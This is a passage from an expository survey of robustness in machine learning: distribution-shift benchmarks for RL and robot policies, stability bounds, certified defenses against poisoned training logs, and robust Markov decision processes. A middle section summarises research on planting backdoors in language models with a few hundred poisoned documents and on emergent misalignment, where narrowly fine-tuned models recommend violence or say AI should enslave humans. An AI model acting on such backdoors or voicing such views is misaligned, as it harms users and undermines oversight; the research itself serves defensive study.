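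They also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels reveal the agent's mistake. Suppose the cheese is in the corner on 99% of training levels and a mouse can earn at most 1 per level. A mouse that always runs to the corner then earns at most 0.01 less on average than the best policy, so training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best may stop at this one. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same mouse could miss all the reward. Methods that seek out the levels where an agent does worst usually worked with smaller shares of revealing levels, but most also failed once those levels were rare enough.

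### Does robustness to one shift carry over to others?

The changes in lava world and CoinRun were chosen to expose a particular weakness, so we cannot tell from those results how common such failures are. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. Its main comparison covers 14 of the library's 17 algorithms designed for robustness and all six of its standard ones, on simulated walking robots, robot hands and arms, mazes and vehicles. After training, the researchers ran each policy under altered conditions, 220 in all. For the walking robots, for example, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by between 10% and 40%. They put all scores on a common scale, where 0 is the score of a very poor policy (usually a random one) and 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

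The robust algorithms scored higher at every size of shift, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points for the smallest shifts to 5.1 for the largest, while both groups' scores fell. Part of that lead came from the ordinary algorithms that the robust ones build on. The two robust families that learn by acting in the environment scored 5.5 and 6.6 points higher than their own base algorithms. For the three families that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, the differences were 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1 points, and the uncertainty ranges for the last two include zero.

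Chen and colleagues ran 22 further settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to find out which algorithm withstands which kind of shift. Robustness to one kind of shift sometimes carried over to another. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies what the agent observes, did best against errors in both observations and actions. DR-SAC, which trains under randomly varied physics, did best when the physics changed and when commands took effect late. But the kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking could well be different on another task, since almost all these results come from a single simulated robot.

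Real deployments usually change several things at once. A combined test on Hopper varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its commands. The two strongest algorithms, one of each learning type, fell below half their normal scores, a larger drop than any single change caused. The delay was only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), but delay alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that corrects its balance too late falls over. A second combined test, on a robot arm, gave a similar result but is weak evidence about small shifts, because its settings included link masses from 3% of normal to 32 times normal.

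### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best of these models succeed almost every time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks with household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The table gives the success rates of three of them, in percent.

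| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Noise in the images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

On the unaltered tasks, the three models' success rates are within three percentage points. After a change of viewpoint they differ by up to 55 points, and a different model does best when the starting pose changes instead. A benchmark without such changes would therefore be almost useless to a buyer choosing between them. Some of the differences have simple causes. For example, OpenVLA-OFT has a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes little when the main camera moves. A version without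 the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after a change of viewpoint.

Rewording the instructions had a fairly small effect, but Fei and colleagues found that this was largely because OpenVLA-OFT ignored them. When they left the instruction blank, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then changed the goal to another object in the same scene, for instance from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to carry out the original task. An unchanged choice is correct only if the right action is also unchanged, so a good test should include some changes that require the agent to act differently.

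Newer models do much better. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded on 87.8% of the altered tasks and 98.2% of the original ones. When the starting pose was changed, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models from 2025. But it still failed nearly seven times as often on the altered tasks as on the original ones (12.2% against 1.8%). *ΔWAM* describes changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects as unsolved.

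A training method that makes one model more robust to some change may do nothing for another model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied one new training method to two base models, Ovis-U1 and Wan, and compared each with a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks. Among the tasks with a changed viewpoint, Ovis-U1 trained with the method solved 71 that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. For Wan the numbers were 31 and 28, which is no real difference. Of the seven kinds of change, Ovis-U1 improved on all but starting poses, and Wan on all but backgrounds.

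How much a shift changes an image is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues trained a more recent model, π₀.₅, to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. At the strongest setting they tested, the model kept 95% of its normal score under a change in gravity but only 33% under blur. The blur altered the images by only 13% by their measure, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely lowered the score. The score measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the battery went in.

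### What a passed test leaves open

A single failed test proves that a policy is not robust and gives engineers a concrete case to work on, but a passed test covers only the situations that the testers tried. Leike and colleagues likewise conclude that their own test worlds can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. The number of possible tests also grows very quickly. The seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus can occur in 127 combinations, and each combination allows endless variation in details such as camera angles and object positions.

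A policy can also pass because the test measures task success but not safety. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and tested it under 14 shifts that went beyond the training conditions. Two algorithms, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, both succeeded about 99.6% of the time. SPiDR-PPO, which is designed to respect safety limits, kept the strain on the arm's joints within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did. Anyone who needs a safe policy could therefore use only SPiDR-PPO, and it would still exceed the limit in about one episode in six.

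An agent's average return can hide a decline in its performance. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents in an environment that drifts steadily away from training. All three have an average return of 10, but one holds steady while another starts highest and finishes lowest. An evaluator would notice that decline only by plotting returns over time. For tests in a simulator, the paper recommends running the same policy with the same random seeds twice, once with the shift and once without. If the simulator is otherwise deterministic, any difference between the two runs must come from the shift.

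An average over single attempts can also hide inconsistency. Suppose an AI model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, and the same chance on each of four close variants. If its errors are independent, it will pass only 86% of the time on a stricter test that requires all five answers to be right. A fall from 97% to 86% would therefore not prove that small changes to a question confuse the model. But a user who needs every answer to be right has just as much of a problem when the model fails by chance as when it fails because of the wording.

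### Good averages and rare situations

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in American cities, have been deployed far more extensively than any of these test policies. According to the company's published analyses, they are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo has nevertheless issued several recalls to correct software faults.

A driverless taxi service can have a good crash record and still have a serious fault, because an average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose a service gives 500,000 rides a week, one ride in 100,000 meets a confusing road closure, and the cars handle every such closure wrongly. They would still handle 99.999% of rides correctly, but they would fail five times a week. These failures would not affect the injury rate unless somebody got hurt, so injury counts are a poor way to detect a fault that has so far been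 harmless by luck.

Rare situations also tend to cluster. Over a whole year, few rides meet any particular road closure, but on the day it happens, every car on that road meets it. For those cars, the situation is thousands of times as common as in the record, which is the kind of shift that a large density ratio describes. Cars running the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a barrier may be the only one who does. Millions more miles of ordinary driving would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they would provide little evidence about what the cars do at the next closure unless they included many closures.

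## What happens when the training data are slightly altered?

In the tests described so far, the policy stayed fixed while the environment changed. An error in the training data can change the policy the agent learns. The engineers who sent their robot over 500 planks counted ten slips. If, for example, they had logged one safe step as a slip, they would have counted eleven and estimated a slip rate of 2.2%. They would then have valued crossing at 0.895, just below the detour, and the robot would have learned to take the detour.

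### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much the result of learning changes when a single training example changes. Let A(S) be the model that an algorithm learns from a dataset S of n examples, and let S′ differ from S in one example. Write ℓ(A(S), z) for the model's loss, or error, on a test example z. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ε if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε

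for every possible S, S′ and z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this definition as deliberately stringent, since one number has to cover every dataset and every test example.

A stable algorithm cannot overfit much. Swapping a new example from the same distribution into the training set changes the loss on that example by at most ε. The new example could equally have been in the training set from the start, so on average the loss on new examples exceeds the loss on training examples by at most ε.

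For some algorithms, ε has a simple formula. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps of sizes α₁, α₂ and so on. If the loss is a smooth, convex function of the parameters and changes at a rate of at most L, the average effect of replacing one example is at most (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + …). With L = 1, n = 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, this bound is 0.002. The algorithm is therefore more stable with more data and shorter training.

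Neural networks do not meet these conditions. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that most use a component with a sharp corner, which makes the loss non-smooth, and that a well-known stability bound assumes the algorithm sees each example only once, whereas training usually makes several passes. Uniform stability also ignores the actual data, so it must cover datasets and test examples that would never occur. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, found that bounds of this kind are vacuous even for small networks, meaning that they rule out no possible error. In a two-dimensional test problem, the test point with the worst stability lay far from any real data.

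Another approach is to compute the effect for the dataset at hand. A program follows training step by step and keeps a box of parameter values large enough to contain every network that could result from replacing up to k examples. The damage can be no greater than the variation in loss across the final box. These bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than the other provable bounds, but the box always includes some networks that training cannot produce, and this excess grows with the depth of the network and the length of training. The largest application was to a small classifier on top of a language model, not to the language model itself.

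### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A designer can avoid this calculation by setting up training so that each record can influence only a small part of the result. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed logs without trying any actions itself. The logs consist of trajectories, which are records of single runs.

The method first divides the trajectories into separate parts, say 50. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part based only on its own contents, so changing one trajectory never moves another to a different part. For video games, Wu and colleagues add up all the pixel values in a trajectory and take the remainder after dividing by 50. The same learning algorithm then trains one policy on each part. In every situation, all 50 policies vote and the agent takes the action with the most votes.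 A fixed order of preference settles ties.

Suppose 35 policies vote for the bridge and 15 for the detour. Adding or deleting one trajectory affects only one part of the training data, and so at most one policy. At worst, that policy switches from the bridge to the detour, which reduces the bridge's lead by two votes. Ten such changes produce a tie at 25 votes each. The choice is therefore safe against any ten changes if ties go to the bridge, or any nine if ties go to the detour. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new one may belong to a different part from the old one, so a guarantee against ten changes covers five replacements.

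This certificate holds whatever the altered trajectories contain and whichever learning algorithm was used. Engineers who have only the possibly corrupted logs can also apply it in reverse. If those logs differ from the true ones by at most ten changes, the true logs would have led to the same choice. But the certificate guarantees only that the choice would be the same, and the bridge may still be the worse route.

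The certificate is also useless against an error that slightly alters many records. At a slip rate of 3%, about 70 of 500 logged crossings end in a slip. The faulty sensor that misses every third slip would corrupt about 23 of these trajectories, which counts as 46 changes. The certificate covers at most 25 changes, even when all 50 policies agree.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator called Highway. The table gives their results for 50 parts and a standard learning algorithm.

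| Environment | Changes tolerated per decision, on average | Reward of one policy trained on all the data | Reward of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Freeway is easy to certify because its player nearly always moves forward, so the policies mostly agree. In Breakout the paddle has to change direction often, and the average decision tolerates only two changes, or one replaced trajectory out of 209,049. The vote also seems to reduce reward more in Breakout, though scores varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain.

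Pooling votes over several recent situations can make a close decision more robust. In an example with six policies, a 3–3 tie tolerates no changes to the training data. The policies had agreed much more in the preceding situations, so pooling the last seven gives 36 votes to 6, which tolerates two changes. Pooling works only if the right action seldom changes. With votes pooled over four situations, the reward fell from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in Highway.

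*COPA* also certifies a minimum total reward, by exploring every course a game could take if the altered data changed some of the votes. The number of courses grows exponentially, so the search was practical only for the first 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Training with noise

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed both restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique originally designed to stop published statistics from revealing any one person's data. They add random noise at each training step to blur the influence of individual records. If two datasets D and D′ differ by at most r changes, then for any set of possible policies,

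P(a policy in the set | D) ≤ e^ε × P(a policy in the set | D′) + δ,

where ε grows with r and shrinks with the amount of noise. If the total reward lies between 0 and b and averages J on the original data, its average on the altered data is at least e^(−ε)(J − bδ). With ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the agent keeps at least 61% of its reward.

Noise makes the policy worse, and so does splitting the data. In Freeway, a moderate amount of noise lowered the average reward from 20.1 to 16.6, close to the 16.4 that COPA earned on the same data. With that much noise, the average decision tolerated 59 altered trajectories, compared with 10 for COPA. In Breakout, similar noise also lowered the reward by about 17%, but the average decision tolerated 7.6 altered trajectories, only slightly more than COPA's 6.6.

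Liu and colleagues report a large increase in the share of Freeway data that can be corrupt before the certified reward falls by half, from 0.008% with COPA to 7.17% with their method. But their dataset has only 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one. The lower figure presumably refers to the original COPA dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it amounts to about ten. Since 7.17% of 976 is about 70, the number of corrupt trajectories that can be tolerated increases about sevenfold.

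### A small number of documents

No certificate of this kind covers the training of a large language model, and experiments suggest that tiny alterations can matter. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest such study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. The behaviour in this study was writing gibberish, which is harmless.

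One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

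The total variation distance between the clean and poisoned training distributions is close to zero. But the ratio of poisoned to clean density is very large for text that contains the trigger, because such text is almost absent from the clean data. Even a large number of ordinary documents may therefore do little to correct what the model learns about the trigger. For the same reason, the model shows nothing unusual in tests that omit the trigger.

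The study does not show that behaviours more complex than producing gibberish are as easy to implant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a similar experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a different effect, a general preference for one named thing over another, and found that it faded more in larger models. After fine-tuning on instructions, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that sensitivity depended on model size and on how far training had progressed, so the number of documents needed to poison a model is not always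 the same.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The backdoor changed only what its makers intended, but a finding first reported in 2025 showed that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior much more broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans, an effect Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1,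 while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone was evidently not enough to cause misalignment, and the researchers suggest that the cause is the intent the answers seem to express. The 6,000 fine-tuning examples were a small alteration, a minute fraction of GPT-4o's training data, but every one of them contained insecure code.

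Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications that used bad medical advice or examples of cheating on tests, as well as replications in models that reason before they answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that their susceptibility varied widely, spanning almost the whole of the paper's scale. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently less susceptible than older ones. All eight also became less coherent, and two lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some of their bad answers may reflect incompetence.

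*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalised, the researchers could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but more brittle than earlier work implied. This is a concern for robustness because an incidental property of the data can decide how a model behaves.

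### Remedies that hide the problem

Bad examples in real training data usually come mixed with many good ones. This dilution appears to reduce misalignment on standard questions, but misalignment can still appear when a prompt resembles the bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the prompts asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the bad examples, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared even at 5%. Misalignment also remained on such prompts when the models were trained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code.

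A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the instruction. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this works only if the instruction describes the behaviour, and a similarly worded placebo had no effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction became a trigger for the behaviour, as did harmless instructions of similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

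These results matter in practice because developers already use inoculation prompting in frontier models, according to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). That paper got better results by mixing in examples of the model reporting on itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training, before the model was trained on risky advice. Misalignment outside the subject of that advice fell from 41% to 17%, about the same as with ordinary inoculation prompting.

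### Same data, different behaviour

Training can also give different results when the data are unchanged. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. These models can behave differently on other data, as D'Amour and colleagues found in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

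Suppose the robot learns to recognise slippery planks with a camera, and in training every wet plank was dark and shiny while every dry one was pale and dull. One training run might produce a robot that avoids dark planks and another a robot that avoids shiny ones, only because the runs started from different random parameter values. Both robots would score perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. But at a bridge of dark, dry wood, the first would stop and the second would cross. A stability bound may not cover this difference. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, for example, fix all the random choices in training before they consider replacing any examples.

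The 6,000 examples of insecure code are similarly ambiguous, because they are consistent with both a narrow solution, in which the model writes bad code but is otherwise helpful, and a general one, in which it is harmful across the board. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites evidence that the general solution is easier for a model to learn. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to produce the narrow solution, but found no convincing run that fitted the training data as well and was better aligned. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterwards, which suggests that the starting model helps determine how it generalizes when the data are ambiguous.

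A vote among separately trained policies can reveal some of this ambiguity, because policies that have learned different rules will disagree, but it cannot reveal a preference they all share. If 50 agents learned CoinRun from separate logs in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, they might vote unanimously to run right. The certificate would correctly guarantee that 24 changes to the logs could not alter that decision, but the agents would still run past a coin placed anywhere else.

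## Can a policy be trained to withstand every nearby distribution?

Engineers who doubt their estimate of the slip rate p can train the robot for the worst rate they consider possible. Suppose they believe that p lies between 1% and 3%. Crossing is then worth 0.859 at worst and 0.951 at best, while the detour is worth 0.9 whatever p is. A robot trained to maximise its worst-case value therefore takes the detour. On average, the detour is worth 0.004 less per trip than crossing if p is 2%, 0.051 less if p is 1%, and 0.041 more if p is 3%.

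The general method is distributionally robust optimisation. The designer specifies an uncertainty set of distributions and chooses the decision with the best worst-case average result across that set. The choice does not depend on how likely each distribution is. A slip rate of 1% does not affect the robot's choice, even if the engineers think it far more likely than 3%.

A robust Markov decision process extends this idea to a sequence of decisions. Let V(π, P) be the value of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and let U be the uncertainty set. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes the lowest value of V(π, P) over all P in U. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, established the form that most researchers use today. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) brings together the main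 results. It focuses on uncertain transition probabilities because uncertain rewards are somewhat easier to handle.

### Planning against an opponent

The standard tool for an ordinary Markov decision process is the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust Bellman equation replaces that average with the worst one the uncertainty set allows:

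V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γW(s, a)],

where W(s, a) is the lowest value of Σ P(s′)V(s′) for any next-state distribution P in the set for state s and action a. Researchers describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent called nature, who sees the agent's policy and picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most.

For the bridge, the calculation starts at the far side and works backwards. The worst-case value of crossing is 0.97 before the last plank, 0.97² = 0.941 before the last two, and 0.859 before all five. In tasks without a fixed end, a program can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it to 1% of its original size.

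The set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst one is easy to find when the set is a total variation ball, meaning all distributions within a total variation distance ρ of the nominal one. It is the nominal distribution with probability ρ moved from the best next states to the worst. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, for an average of 7.88. With ρ = 0.05, five percentage points move from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 7.38. With ρ = 0.6, all 50 points from the best state and another 10 from the middle one move to the worst, and the average falls to 2.28.

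*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent formula that requires searching over only one number, α. The program caps every next state's value at α, averages the capped values under the nominal model, and subtracts ρ times the difference between α and the lowest value. The highest result across all values of α is the worst-case average. In the example, the best α is 10 for the small radius and 6 for the large one. This method saves a lot of computation when there are thousands of possible next states.

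### The shape of the set

Uncertainty sets based on different measures can allow similar changes in the probability of common events but vastly different changes for rare ones. Chi-square divergence, another popular measure in this field, takes the relative change in each outcome's probability, squares it, and averages the squares under the nominal distribution. The table shows four sets, each just large enough to let a slip rate of 2% rise to 3%, and how far each lets a rate of one in a million rise.

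| Measure | Radius | One in a million can become |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0.0022 | 0.044% |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.0051 | 0.007% |
| Largest density ratio | 1.5 | 0.00015% |

If the nominal slip rate is zero, only the total variation set includes distributions with a positive slip rate. The other three sets are therefore little help to a designer who worries about events missing from the training data. Total variation may be far too pessimistic, though, if the designer trusts the list of possible events.

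Limiting the density ratio is also equivalent to a form of risk aversion. If no outcome can become more than ten times as likely, the worst possible average equals the average over the worst tenth of outcomes under the nominal distribution. As Grand-Clément explains, an agent that evaluates the future this way at every step is solving a robust Markov decision process, even if its designers were only trying to guard against bad luck.

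Total variation sets can reverse a decision because, in the usual definition, they allow transitions to any state, including one that the agent could not reach from where it stands. Suppose the engineers allow a radius of 0.01 at every step of both routes, and the detour takes 20 steps. In the worst case, the robot then has a 1% chance of landing in the river at each step on dry land, which lowers the detour's value to 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736. Crossing the bridge is still worth 0.859, so it becomes the robust choice. The engineers can avoid this by giving each transition its own radius, as Grand-Clément suggests, with smaller radii where they have more observations. If they have hardly tested the detour, though, the lower value may be appropriate.

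### Why most sets are rectangular

The robust Bellman equation treats each state separately, so it gives the right answer only if nature can choose separately in each state. Researchers call a set rectangular if nature's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. The name comes from geometry, where a point's horizontal position in an upright rectangle doesn't restrict its vertical position.

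Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because nature's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process. The states are the same, nature's actions are the permitted transition probabilities, and its reward is the agent's loss. Any standard planning method can therefore find nature's best reply to a fixed policy. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the policy still earns at least its worst-case value when the transition probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay in the set.

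However, the worst case in a rectangular set can combine errors that could never occur together. Suppose a robot's path has a wooden stretch that fails 10% of the time in wet weather and a clay stretch that fails 10% of the time in dry weather, and neither fails otherwise. The robot gets through 90% of the time in either weather. But the rectangular set includes a case where the wood is wet and the clay is dry, so the path appears to be worth only 0.81. The robot would therefore choose a safe alternative worth 0.85, and lose 0.05 on average whatever the weather.

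On the bridge, this problem arises when the planks can have different slip rates. If each of the five planks independently has a rate of 1% or 3%, with equal chances, the robust robot always plans for all five having the higher rate, even though this happens only one time in 32. The problem does not arise when all planks share the same rate, because 3% is then the worst rate for every plank.

The set can be rectangular in a stricter or a looser sense. Under sa-rectangularity, the stricter one, nature chooses separately for each state and action. Under s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within that state may have to be linked. For example, a robot may have to choose between two doors, one of which leads to a charger, with nature setting the probability that it is the left one. An s-rectangular set can require the charger to be behind one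 of the doors, so a robot that tosses a coin finds it half the time whatever probability nature sets. An sa-rectangular set lets nature put the charger behind neither door, so no policy is guaranteed any chance of finding it. Sa-rectangular sets are more pessimistic, but they always have a best policy that needs no randomness, which makes it simpler to compute and explain.

Neither sense rewards the agent for learning as it acts. Suppose the robot returns to the doors every second step, earns 1 each time it finds the charger, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the charger stays behind the same door, a robot that remembers its first attempt can guarantee 4.29, while one that tosses a coin every time can guarantee 2.37. But if nature may choose any p between 0 and 1, it can pick one half, and the first attempt then provides no information about the next. Memory therefore doesn't raise the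 guarantee here, nor does it for any other convex rectangular set.

### Sets that link the states

Describing the links between states is the obvious remedy, but it can make the problem intractable. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The proof uses an old puzzle that asks whether some round trip on a map of n towns visits every town exactly once. An agent with no choices to make wanders along the roads and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities must add up to 1 both for the roads out of each town and for the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links the probabilities set at different towns and keeps the average time between visits home to at most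 n steps. Nature can therefore push the agent's value no lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it can reach that limit only if the round trip exists. So a program that could compute the worst-case value exactly could also determine whether there is such a trip.

Rectangularity can't be weakened much in general. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular after adding all mixtures of its members. Some linked sets remain tractable when rewards depend only on the current state and action, such as a set in which every transition is a fixed mixture of a few shared factors, each of which nature can vary. But every policy without memory then has the same worst-case value under this linked set as under the sa-rectangular set that ignores the links, so the linked set is no less cautious.

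A different approach limits how many times the transition probabilities may depart from the nominal model in a run. It is called "lightning does not strike twice", after the case in which they may depart at most once. On the bridge, one plank could then have a slip rate of 3% while the other four stayed at 2%, and crossing would be worth 0.895 at worst instead of 0.859. With two such planks it would be worth 0.886. The detour is still slightly better. A planner can solve this problem by adding the number of departures so far to the state. Grand-Clément objects that the agent would have to know that number but usually observes only what happened. A robot that slips cannot tell whether the plank had a slip rate of 2% or 3%.

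### How much data robust learning needs

The nominal model has to come from data, and one might expect a more demanding goal to need more of it. Shi and colleagues found that this depends on the set. They assume a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action, and ask how many samples a learner needs to come within ε of the best possible worst-case value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary learning with S states and A actions needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. For a total variation set of radius ρ, the robust learner needs

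SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{1/(1 − γ), 1/ρ}.

This is never more than ordinary learning needs. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it is a tenth as many.

The saving arises partly because the agent's decisions matter less in the robust problem. At each step, nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ, whatever the agent does, so the consequences of a choice last for only about 1/ρ steps. The worst-case values of the best and worst states therefore differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), or about 9 in this example, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. The learned policy is close to optimal for the worst case but may not be for the nominal model.

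Chi-square sets can require far more data. With a radius of 1 and γ = 0.99, the robust learner needs about 100 times as many samples as an ordinary one. Within such a set, the probability of a fall can rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1%, but it cannot rise from zero. The learner must therefore find out whether a fall is rare or impossible, and 1,000 samples would probably not be enough to tell.

KL sets raise the same difficulty. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on the number of samples needed, which depend on the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. When the radius is below both that probability and (1 − γ)², the number is of the same order as for ordinary learning. For larger radii it can grow steeply, but the exact rate is unknown. With γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1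 and a smallest probability of one in a million, the bounds put it between 100 and 300,000 times the number for ordinary learning, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Few real learners have such a simulator. Shi and colleagues obtain similar results for learning from logs by replacing SA with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data made up by the rarest combination of state and action. If the robot crossed wet planks in only one of 100,000 logged steps, 1/μ is at least 100,000, even if the problem has only 50 such combinations. The results give no guarantee if the log contains no wet crossings.

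Agents that learn by acting face a further obstacle, because in training they may never visit the states that matter most in the worst case, as in the two-state example from Lu and colleagues. All these results also concern problems with finitely many states and actions. Chen and colleagues note in their monograph that sharp statistical results exist only in relatively basic settings. Designers of robots with cameras and neural networks have to approximate the inner minimum, and the robust algorithms tested in *RobustRLlib* performed only modestly better than ordinary ones.

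### Setting the radius

All of these results take the radius as given. In practice, according to Shi and colleagues, designers often pick the set by hand.

The most principled way to choose a radius is from a confidence interval. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy earns at least its computed worst-case value with at least 95% probability, because that value is the minimum over all models in the set. Ten slips on 500 planks give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3.4%, at which crossing is worth 0.84, so the engineers' range of 1% to 3% was a little too narrow for 95% confidence. The interval shrinks as they test more planks, and if the measured rate stays at 2%, the bridge becomes the robust choice after roughly 108,000 planks.

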